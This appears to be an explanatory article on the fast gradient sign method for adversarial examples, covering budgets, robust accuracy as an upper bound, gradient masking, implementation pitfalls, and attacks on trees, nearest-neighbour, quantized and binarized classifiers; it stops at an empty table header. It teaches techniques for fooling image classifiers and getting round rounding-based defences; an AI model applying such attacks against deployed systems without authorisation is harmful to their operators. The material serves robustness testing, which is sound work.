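# The fast gradient sign method and why it fails on classifiers with missing, flat or misleading gradients

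## What the fast gradient sign method is and what its results mean

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once, then moves every input feature by the same small amount in whichever direction should raise the loss. Testers use it to estimate how many of a classifier's correct answers would survive an attack. Much of its appeal is that it takes about as much computation as running a network forwards once and backwards once.

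### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale or three per pixel for colour. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

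Take a classifier that has to choose between the digits 3, 5 and 8, and suppose it gives an image of a 3 the logits 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the digit 3 gets a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which here comes to 0.07. At a probability of 0.01 the loss would be 4.6. A related quantity is the logit margin: the correct class's logit minus the combined score of all the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). In the example it is 5 − ln(e² + e¹), or about 2.7. The loss depends on the logits only through this margin *m*,

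$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m}),$$

so a large margin means a loss close to zero.

Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the input gradient, which has one entry per input feature and gives the rate at which the loss changes with that feature. For MNIST, the standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the input gradient has 784 entries. If one pixel's entry is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003; if the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all 784 entries in one backward pass. An attack that uses the model's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack, and one that uses only the model's outputs, or some other model, is called a black-box attack.

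### A slow search, then a single step

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that neural networks misclassify images that differ almost imperceptibly from ones they get right. The same change could also fool a different network, trained on a different part of the data. Their way of finding such changes was slow. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), it looked for an image *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

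$$c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_l(x')$$

Here *l* is a wrong label the attacker picks, the loss is small when the network gives that label, and *c* sets the weight on staying close to the original image *x*. The method minimized the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, and also had to search for the value of *c* that gave the closest successful image.

That much computation was an obstacle for anyone who wanted to train a network on its own adversarial examples, because training constantly needs new ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, December 2014) introduced the one-step method and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of many inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. If that is right, one gradient is enough to work out which way to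 push each pixel, and FGSM uses it to do so. The method was therefore introduced to demonstrate a hypothesis and to generate training data quickly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow co-wrote, states that FGSM was never intended as a strong test of robustness.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues promoted a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted range of change. They also restarted the attack from many random points within that range to see whether the result depended on the starting point.

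### The budget

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works. FGSM fixes the size of the change beforehand, and that size is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε): the largest change that the attacker may make to any single input feature. In symbols, if δ is the list of changes, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The quantity on the left is the maximum norm, or L-infinity norm. It is the size of the largest change to any single feature, regardless of how many features change.

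*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard that sets the budget at 8/255, about 0.031, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each stored colour value may therefore move by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the budget is 4/255. Every value can move at once, so these small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces an image at a straight-line distance of about 1.7 from the original. That is more than three times the 0.5 that the same leaderboard allows when it measures by straight-line distance.

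The budget also lets a tester call the changed answer an error, because a small enough change should leave the true label the same. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds from earlier work that are meant to be this small. The right threshold depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that the pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the changed digits. Nobody claims that real attackers respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues call this model of an attacker highly limited, but keep it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

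### What a failed attack leaves open

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, show an MNIST image that their network correctly classified as a 7 with confidence 0.9986. After FGSM changed the image with a budget of 0.15, the network classified it as a 1 with confidence 0.71. This shows that a change within that budget can make the network misclassify this image. The result holds whether the attacker found the change with a good gradient, a bad gradient or a lucky guess, because anyone can run the network on the changed image and see the wrong answer.

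If the network had still classified the image as a 7, the tester would have learned something about that one changed image but very little about the others. FGSM tries only one combination of pixel changes. Each of the 784 pixels can go up or down by the maximum allowed amount, which gives 2^784 possible combinations, a number with 237 digits, not counting smaller changes.

The same network shows how much this matters for a whole test set. Scaled to 1,000 images, Hummel and colleagues' results at a budget of 0.15 look like this:

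| Test | Images still classified correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 986 |
| FGSM | 602 |
| PGD, 20 steps from a random start | 325 |

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after a stated attack at a stated budget, so this network has a robust accuracy of 60.2% against FGSM and 32.5% against PGD. Of the 602 images that survived FGSM, at least 277 had adversarial examples within the very same budget, because PGD found them. About the 325 that survived PGD, nobody knows. A better attack might break 50 of them or all of them. Even combining the two attacks already in the table could lower the figure, if FGSM happened to break an image that PGD missed.

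A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images it gets right under *every* change that the budget allows. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Any attack gives an upper bound, so "robust accuracy 60.2% under FGSM" means that the true value is at most 60.2%, and it may be zero. Lower bounds have to come from certification methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a particular input. Croce and colleagues note that these methods often understate robustness by a lot.

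Many failed attacks are little evidence of robustness if the attacks were poorly chosen. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make the more general point that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

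### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

A gradient-based attack can fail because the model's gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples that do exist. Any such case is called gradient masking. Every gradient-based attack would also fail on a classifier with no adversarial examples inside the budget, but in that case the classifier is robust. A tester can't tell the two situations apart from the failed attack alone. According to Carlini and colleagues, masking may stop the attack without shrinking the set of changes that fool the model.

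Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere, whatever weights the network has learned. A network with an ordinary, fully differentiable architecture can also end up with misleading gradients after training, but this is gradient masking rather than obfuscation because the design didn't force it. The term obfuscated gradients also covers defences whose designers broke the gradient by accident, provided that the design is the cause.

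They found three forms of gradient obfuscation. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as running a network repeatedly and feeding each output back in as the next input.

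Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partially, using purpose-built attacks that stayed within the budgets the defenders had set.

### FGSM in 2026, and the standard test

FGSM is still used in practice. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) introduces a task in which AI agents audit medical prediction models. FGSM is the task's "primary gradient-based robustness test" and accounts for 35% of each model's security score. The rest comes from tests of privacy, calibration (whether the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur), and distance to the decision boundary.

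One model in the task, an ensemble of decision trees that classifies breast-cancer samples, scores a perfect 1.0 on the FGSM component and 90.41 out of 100 overall. Any total of 80 or more gets the verdict "production". But decision trees have no useful gradient, so the audit takes its attack directions from a simpler substitute model. Eniolade concedes that the perfect score could mean either that the model resists the attack or that the substitute never produced a direction that mattered. The evaluation can't distinguish between the two. Without the 35 points from FGSM, the total would be 55.41, and any total below 65 gets the verdict "not recommended". The task also grades its AI agents by comparing their numbers with stored reference values, so an agent gets full marks for reproducing the 1.0 under either explanation.

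Hummel and colleagues use FGSM more safely. They chose it for a teaching study because it takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but they also report PGD results at every perturbation budget. Without the PGD results, a reader would have taken the 60.2% from FGSM as the network's score.

For published claims about robust image classifiers, the standard evaluation is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, calls it "currently the standard tool" of the RobustBench leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

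- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and works on the cross-entropy loss
- the same algorithm aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from differences between logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a black-box search that needs no gradient at all

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic checks that each attack has converged, and the variety of methods. The result is still an upper bound, so RobustBench also lists any lower figure that another attack gets for a model.

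Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack tests at a single budget, although one model can be more robust than another at a small ε and less robust at a larger one. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places. They also object that AutoAttack gives no way to tell whether a high score comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. They propose instead a set of attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, so that one evaluation produces a curve of robust accuracy against budget. RobustBench's rankings still use AutoAttack.

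RobustBench does not accept the kinds of classifiers on which FGSM is least informative: those whose input gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness when they run, and those that solve an optimization problem for each input. Croce and colleagues excluded them because such designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and because no standard evaluation works reliably across them. Testing one therefore requires an attack built for that design.

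## Computing the attack and checking its assumptions

FGSM relies on an approximation: close to the original image, the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the pixels. Write *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label and *gᵢ* for the input gradient's entry for feature *i*. If the attacker adds a change δᵢ to each feature, the approximation puts the new loss at

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

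The attacker can't alter the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each feature has its own term and its own limit, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where *gᵢ* is positive the best change is +ε, and where it is negative the best change is −ε. Where it is zero the approximation gives no reason to move either way, and the sign function, which returns 0 for 0, leaves the feature alone. This gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published:

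$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that this is a closed-form solution, so computing it requires no search.

The method uses the sign of the gradient because the maximum norm limits each feature's change to ε separately. Changing one feature by less than ε doesn't allow any other to change by more, so the attacker gains nothing from the smaller change. If the budget instead limited straight-line distance, the best change would be proportional to the gradient itself, and features with large gradients would change most.

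### A classifier on which the attack is exact

Logistic regression is a two-class method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts the positive class if this score is above zero. For an image of the positive class the score *s* is the logit margin, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which always rises as the score falls. The attacker therefore wants the lowest possible score. Since the score is exactly linear, the way to get it is to subtract ε from every pixel with a positive weight and add ε to every pixel with a negative one. The score drops by exactly

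$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Suppose a linear classifier takes two pixels as input, with weights (2, −1) and no constant. The image (0.5, 0.4) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the classifier correctly labels it positive, with a probability of 0.65. The input gradient of the loss is (−0.71, 0.35). At a budget of 0.25, FGSM darkens the first pixel to 0.25 and brightens the second to 0.65. The new score is 2 × 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the predicted class flips. The score drops by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.

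The straight-line approximation gave a new loss of 0.70, but the actual loss is 0.77. This error doesn't affect the attack, which needs only the direction to move each pixel. The FGSM image is one corner of the square of permitted images around the original, and the classifier's scores at the other three corners are 0.35, 0.85 and 1.35. Of the four full-sized changes, only the one FGSM produces fools the classifier.

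At a budget of 0.1, the attack would lower the score only to 0.3 and would fail. No other change within the budget could lower it further, so in this case the failure would prove that the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The same reasoning doesn't hold for classifiers with three or more classes, even linear ones. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single change usually can't line up with the weights of every class, and the gradient at the original image may favour a wrong class that isn't the easiest to reach.

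*Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) works through an example of a linear classifier with ten features and weights of 1 or −1. The original input scores −3, which gives class 1 a probability of about 5%. Moving every feature by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 and takes the probability to 88%. Each feature adds only 0.5, so the attacker would need to move seven to get the score above zero.

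On an image with 784 pixels, with a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and a budget of 0.25, the attack moves the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8, although the average pixel contributes only 0.0125. That is enough to lower a probability from 0.99 to about 0.005. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is about 0.35. The attack's total effect grows with the number of pixels only if the weights don't shrink to match, so a classifier with four times as many pixels and weights a quarter of the size would see the same shift of 9.8.

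### Setting up the test

The tester first has to choose the budget and the scale on which it applies. Kurakin and colleagues count in stored pixel levels, so their budget of 16 is 16/255, or 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. Many networks also normalize their inputs, which makes it easy to apply the budget on the wrong scale. The official PyTorch tutorial on FGSM, Inkawhich (2018), *Adversarial Example Generation*, normalizes MNIST pixels by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. Adding 0.25 to a normalized value would change the real pixel by only 0.077, so the tutorial undoes the normalization before it adds the change. Its network classifies 99.1% of test images correctly without an attack, 96.1% at a budget of 0.05, 87.4% at 0.1 and 27.2% at 0.25. A tester who meant to use 0.25 but forgot to undo the normalization would probably have reported an accuracy of around 90%.

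The next step is to compute the loss, usually cross-entropy. The loss function must match what the network outputs, whether probabilities or logits. The FGSM routine in Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting and testing models, defaults to minus the logarithm of the network's output for the specified class. This is cross-entropy if the output is a probability. If the output is a logit, this loss leaves out the scores of all the other classes, and it is undefined when the logit is negative.

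Testers normally attack images in batches, and the default loss in the common frameworks is the average over the batch. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ImageNet networks with batches of 1 to 128 images and found that larger batches produced weaker attacks. The largest drop was in PGD's success rate against one network under a straight-line budget, which fell from 94.5% to 85.5%. The effect was smaller under the maximum norm. In exact arithmetic, dividing every gradient entry by 128 changes no signs, so FGSM should be unaffected, but an entry that is already tiny can become too small for the computer to represent. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them removed the problem and required no extra computation. They also found that 16-bit numbers weakened the attacks at every batch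 size.

The formula needs a label, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recommend using the one that the model predicts instead of the true label. They trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples made with the true label, and it then classified 76.6% of unchanged images correctly but between 86% and 89% of the attacked ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label, and they believe that the network had learned to recognize the change. The effect disappeared when they used one-step attacks that don't need the true label.

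That recommendation only affects images that the model misclassifies, because on all the others the predicted label is the true one. A tester can get the same protection by attacking only the correctly classified images and counting the rest as errors, as Inkawhich does. Robust accuracy then can't exceed ordinary accuracy. With either precaution, a network trained with FGSM may still detect the attack's pattern in the correctly classified images, so it also needs testing with a different attack.

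FGSM as described so far is untargeted: any wrong class will do. The targeted version picks a wrong class *t* and lowers the loss for it, so the plus becomes a minus:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues chose *t* either at random or as the class that the network considered least likely. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, while aiming for the least likely class can make it label a dog as an aeroplane. Both mistakes count the same for robust accuracy. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks produce identical images, because lowering the loss for one class raises it for the other. The sign in the code is worth checking, because the wrong sign helps the classifier instead of attacking it. In the two-pixel example,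 it would produce (0.75, 0.15) and raise the score from 0.6 to 1.35.

The attacked image must also be a valid image. A white pixel at 1 can't get brighter, so the tester clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Without clipping, the attack may fool the classifier with inputs that no image file could hold, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Captum doesn't clip unless the tester sets the bounds. Clipping leaves the attack exact for logistic regression, because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the right direction, but it makes the shift smaller. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so if the signs were random, about half the pixels would have almost no room to move in the required direction, and the shift would fall from 9.8 to about 5.

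Finally, the network should be in evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently in training mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random parts of the network, so the gradient would come from a different version of the network than the one that later classifies the image. Batch normalization rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends evaluation mode even for making adversarial examples during training. One reason is that in training mode, batch normalization layers record the statistics of every intermediate image that PGD produces. In a test, the attack would therefore change the model being tested.

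With those choices made, the whole test is short:

```
put the model in evaluation mode
correct = 0
for each test image x with true label y (pixels from 0 to 1):
    if predict(normalize(x)) != y:
        continue                      # already an error
    loss  = cross_entropy(logits(normalize(x)), y)
    g     = gradient of loss with respect to x
    x_adv = clip(x + epsilon * sign(g), 0, 1)
    if predict(normalize(x_adv)) == y:
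        correct = correct + 1
robust_accuracy = correct / number of test images
```

Normalization is part of the computation here, so both the gradient and the budget refer to the unnormalized pixel values. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) ask anyone who publishes a result to state the software version, the attack and all of its settings. They warn that a weak implementation of the attack can raise the score, as most of the mistakes above would.

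### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on several classifiers that had no defence against it. Their simplest case was logistic regression that told 3s from 7s on MNIST. It made 1.6% errors on the original images and 99% after FGSM at a budget of 0.25. They also tested classifiers that distinguish all the classes:

| Classifier | Data | Budget | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in the wrong answers |
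|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shallow softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the network is piecewise linear. A radial basis function (RBF) network is confident only near a point it has learned, and its response fades with distance from that point.

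Random guessing among ten digits gives a 90% error rate, so the softmax classifier did worse than guessing. The maxout network's error rate was close to that of guessing, but its confidence shows that it wasn't guessing. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their linear explanation. As a control, they trained a maxout network on images with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by the full budget, and FGSM still caused an 86.2% error rate.

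The researchers preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images so that their standard deviation was roughly 0.5. The budget of 0.1 applies to those values, so it is not comparable with the 8/255 that RobustBench uses.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that RBF networks resist adversarial examples. Their low confidence under attack partly supports this, since a system could reject such uncertain answers. Their lower error rate is much weaker evidence, because an attack built on a straight-line approximation should do worst on the least linear classifier, whether or not that classifier is robust. The same caution applies when comparing ordinary networks. At a budget of 0.25, Inkawhich's network misclassified 72.8% of examples, against 89.4% for the maxout network. Inkawhich's network could be more robust, or a single gradient could be a poorer guide to attacking it.

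### Four conditions

FGSM needs four things to be true of the classifier and the software that computes its gradient:

1. The gradient exists. Decision trees and rounding operations jump from one value to another, and backpropagation gets nothing useful out of them.
2. The gradient is not zero. In a very confident network it can be so small that the computer stores it as zero.
3. The computer gets the signs right. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard 32-bit code rounds the correct logit's gradient to zero above a logit margin of about 16.6 while the other logits' gradients survive, and the lopsided remainder can have the wrong signs.
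4. The signs stay valid across the whole step. FGSM measures the gradient only at the original image, and if the loss curves, the direction that raises it there may lead away from the adversarial examples.

If the sign of every gradient component stays the same throughout the permitted region, moving each pixel in its chosen direction can only raise the loss, so FGSM reaches the highest loss in that region. For a two-class classifier, a failed attack would then prove the classifier robust on that image, as it does for logistic regression. If the signs stay the same only along the straight line that FGSM follows, the loss rises all the way along that line, but some other combination of changes may raise it further.

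A small gradient can meet all the conditions. Taking the sign discards the size of each entry, so a small but accurate gradient doesn't weaken the attack. Multiplying the loss in the two-pixel example by one millionth changes the gradient to (−0.00000071, 0.00000035) but leaves the signs the same, so the attacked image is the same and the class still flips.

Some versions of the attack depend on the size of the gradient entries. Kurakin and colleagues tried one that divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking signs, so that only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full budget. Scaling the whole gradient still doesn't change the result, but changing the relative sizes of its entries does. In the two-pixel case, this version moves the second pixel half as far as FGSM does, and at a budget of 0.22 it lowers the score only to 0.05, while FGSM lowers it to −0.06. Captum's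 implementation of FGSM also depends on size, because it leaves a feature unchanged if its gradient entry is no larger than 0.000001. With the scaled-down loss it would return the original two-pixel image, and the tester would count that as a success for the classifier.

The fourth condition often fails even on ordinary networks. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 16/255 made an undefended ImageNet network misclassify 65% of 1,000 images. An attack that took 20 small steps with the same loss, recomputing the gradient at each one, raised this to 78%. When they aimed the small steps at the least likely class, the network misclassified nearly every image.

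## Non-differentiable classifiers: trees, nearest neighbours and quantized networks

Most image classifiers lack a derivative at some inputs, but FGSM still works on them. The most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a kink at 0 where the slope is undefined. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout networks have many kinks, and FGSM still fooled them on most images. An image rarely puts many units exactly at a kink, and when it does, the software can use the slope from one side. For ReLU, PyTorch uses 0, according to a user in the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)* who traced the source code.

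Steps are a much bigger problem. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns both 0.3 and 0.31 into 0, then jumps to 1 just past 0.5. The derivative is undefined at the jumps and zero everywhere else, so it doesn't show how the output depends on the input. Choosing a value for the derivative at the jumps wouldn't help, because almost every input lies between two of them.

### What the software returns

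An error message is the best outcome for a tester. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *How is gradient calculated?*, PyTorch fills in a slope for functions that lack one only at a single point, and raises an error for functions that are non-differentiable more generally. Gradient computation also fails when part of the classifier runs outside PyTorch. If a decision tree from another library receives the image as a plain array, its output has no record of the operations that produced it, so backpropagation can't continue past that point. Requesting the gradient then gives an error or an empty result.

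PyTorch returns a gradient of 0 for rounding instead of raising an error. In the thread *Torch.round() gradient*, a user rounds 1.5 and gets a derivative of 0, even though 1.5 lies exactly on a jump, where the true derivative doesn't exist. An FGSM test on a classifier that rounds its input therefore runs to the end without a warning. The gradient is all zeros, and the sign of 0 is 0, so the "attacked" image is identical to the original and the tester counts it as surviving the attack. Over a whole test set, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at every budget. Code that replaces a missing gradient with zeros to avoid a crash produces the same result.

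### The two-pixel classifier with a quantizer

The two-pixel linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows how little this result can mean. It gave the image (0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.6, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 changed the image to (0.25, 0.65), which flipped the class. Suppose a defender now puts a quantizer in front of it, rounding each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05:

$$q(v) = 0.05 \cdot \mathrm{round}(v/0.05).$$

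The original image passes through unchanged, so its score is still 0.6. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the old one multiplied by the slope of the quantizer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -0.71 \times q'(0.5) = -0.71 \times 0 = 0,$$

and likewise for the second pixel. FGSM returns (0.5, 0.4), and the classifier appears to have resisted the attack.

But 0.25 and 0.65 are both multiples of 0.05, so the old adversarial example also passes through unchanged. Its score is still −0.15 and the class still flips, even though the defence has removed the gradient.

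Rounding moves each pixel by at most 0.025, so it can shift the score by at most 2 × 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.075, possibly in the attacker's favour. At a budget of 0.23, the most damaging image for the original classifier is (0.27, 0.63), which scores −0.09. The quantizer rounds it to (0.25, 0.65), which lowers the score to −0.15.

Running PGD instead doesn't fix the test. The gradient is zero at every point PGD visits, so the image is unchanged after 20 steps. With random restarts, each run just tries one random change. Trying small changes to the pixels is no more informative. Darkening the first pixel by 0.01 leaves the score at 0.6, and only a change of more than 0.025 has any effect.

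### Trees, nearest neighbours and bare labels

A decision tree classifies an image by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the first pixel is above 0.45, until it reaches a leaf that holds a class. The tests divide the space of possible images into boxes, and the output is constant within each box. If that test alone decides the class, lowering the first pixel of a correctly classified image from 0.5 to just under 0.45 causes an error, but the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold.

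Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, divides the input space into more and smaller boxes, but the output is still constant within each box. Boosted trees are easier to mistake for differentiable models because they add up a number from each tree and can turn the total into a probability. If three trees contribute 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, the total is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 until some pixel crosses a threshold in one of the trees. A classifier can therefore have a finely graded output without having a useful gradient.

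In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked trees by searching for a nearby leaf with a different class and changing only the features on the path to it. On MNIST, the total change averaged 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on neural networks and logistic regression. Trees' perfect FGSM scores are therefore probably not due to robustness. However, the 1.05% figure can't be converted into a robust accuracy under the maximum norm, because the search doesn't limit the total change or the change to any single pixel.

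A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. The distances change smoothly as the new image changes, but the choice of the closest image changes abruptly. While the same stored image remains the closest, the label stays the same and its derivative is zero.

To run FGSM on this classifier, Papernot and colleagues replaced the choice with a weighted vote in which every stored image takes part and closer ones count for more. The probability of class *c* becomes

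$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{z \text{ in class } c} e^{-\|z-x\|_2^2}}{\sum_{\text{all } z} e^{-\|z-x\|_2^2}} .$$

With just two stored images, *a* with the correct label and *b* with the wrong one, the logit margin is the difference between the squared distances, ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so the margin is linear in the pixels, with gradient 2(*a* − *b*). FGSM brightens every pixel that is brighter in *b* than in *a* and darkens every pixel that is darker, which lowers the margin by 2ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two images. No other attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can lower it more. With thousands of stored images, the gradient may point towards a neighbour that isn't the easiest to reach.

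The smoothed version can also have a gradient too small to be useful. If the nearest correct image is at a squared distance of 20 and the nearest wrong one at 40, the wrong one's weight is smaller by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. The probability of the correct class is then within about two billionths of 1, and the loss is almost flat. Dividing the squared distances by a large enough constant before taking exponentials avoids this without changing which stored image is closest. With any smoothing, the tester still has to run the attacked image through the original classifier, because fooling the smoothed version doesn't show that the image fools the original.

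Any classifier that outputs only a label ends in a step function, even if everything before it is smooth. Papernot and colleagues classify linear support vector machines as non-differentiable because each one outputs the sign of a score. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so anyone who has the weights can attack it instead, as Papernot and colleagues did. A tester who can look inside a model should always check whether it computes a usable score just before choosing the label. Someone who can only send images to a remote service and read the labels cannot do this.

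A majority vote is also a step function, so FGSM can't attack it directly. Papernot and colleagues built an ensemble that output the most common label predicted by a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. It still misclassified 44.14% of the adversarial examples they had made for the logistic regression alone.

### Defences that round the input

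The quantizer in the two-pixel example is the simplest of several defences that put a step in front of an ordinary network. Thermometer encoding, another of these defences, replaces each pixel with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it is above six thresholds. The code stays the same until the pixel crosses 0.7 or falls to 0.6, so its derivative at 0.66 is zero.

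JPEG compression converts each small block of the image into a set of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a constant and rounds the result. Decompression reverses everything except the rounding. The other steps are linear or nearly linear, so only the rounding removes the gradient. A standard JPEG library runs outside the machine learning framework, so the attack probably stops with an error. If JPEG is instead written in PyTorch using PyTorch's rounding function, the gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the classifier gets a perfect score.

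In both cases the network behind the defence still has a normal gradient. Attackers usually get past the defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against both kinds of defence.

### Binarized networks

Binarized networks have step functions inside them. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) describes them as networks whose weights are all −1 or +1 and whose units apply the sign function, so each unit also outputs −1 or +1. They need little memory or power, which suits them to phones and other small devices.

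Backpropagation through a sign function gives zero, so these networks would be impossible to train without a substitute for its derivative. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of their robustness, describes the common solution, which is to use the real sign function in the forward pass and an approximation of its derivative in the backward pass. The best-known approximation is the straight-through estimator, which treats the output as if it rose one for one with the input, usually only for inputs between −1 and 1. FGSM can use the same approximation, but the result is not the network's true gradient, and its signs may be wrong.

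Some networks have binary weights but ordinary activations. FGSM holds the weights fixed and changes only the image, so binary weights don't put a step function between the image and the loss. These networks are a useful comparison because if FGSM fails on them too, a sign activation can't be the reason.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, made that comparison on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They attacked each network twice, once normally and once after multiplying all its logits by a positive number chosen for each image. Multiplying changes the loss and its gradient but leaves the order of the logits, and therefore every prediction, the same. Their attacks, including FGSM, started from a random point within the budget. For VGG-16, a standard image network, accuracy (in %) was as follows:

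| Version of VGG-16 | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled logits | PGD | PGD, rescaled logits |
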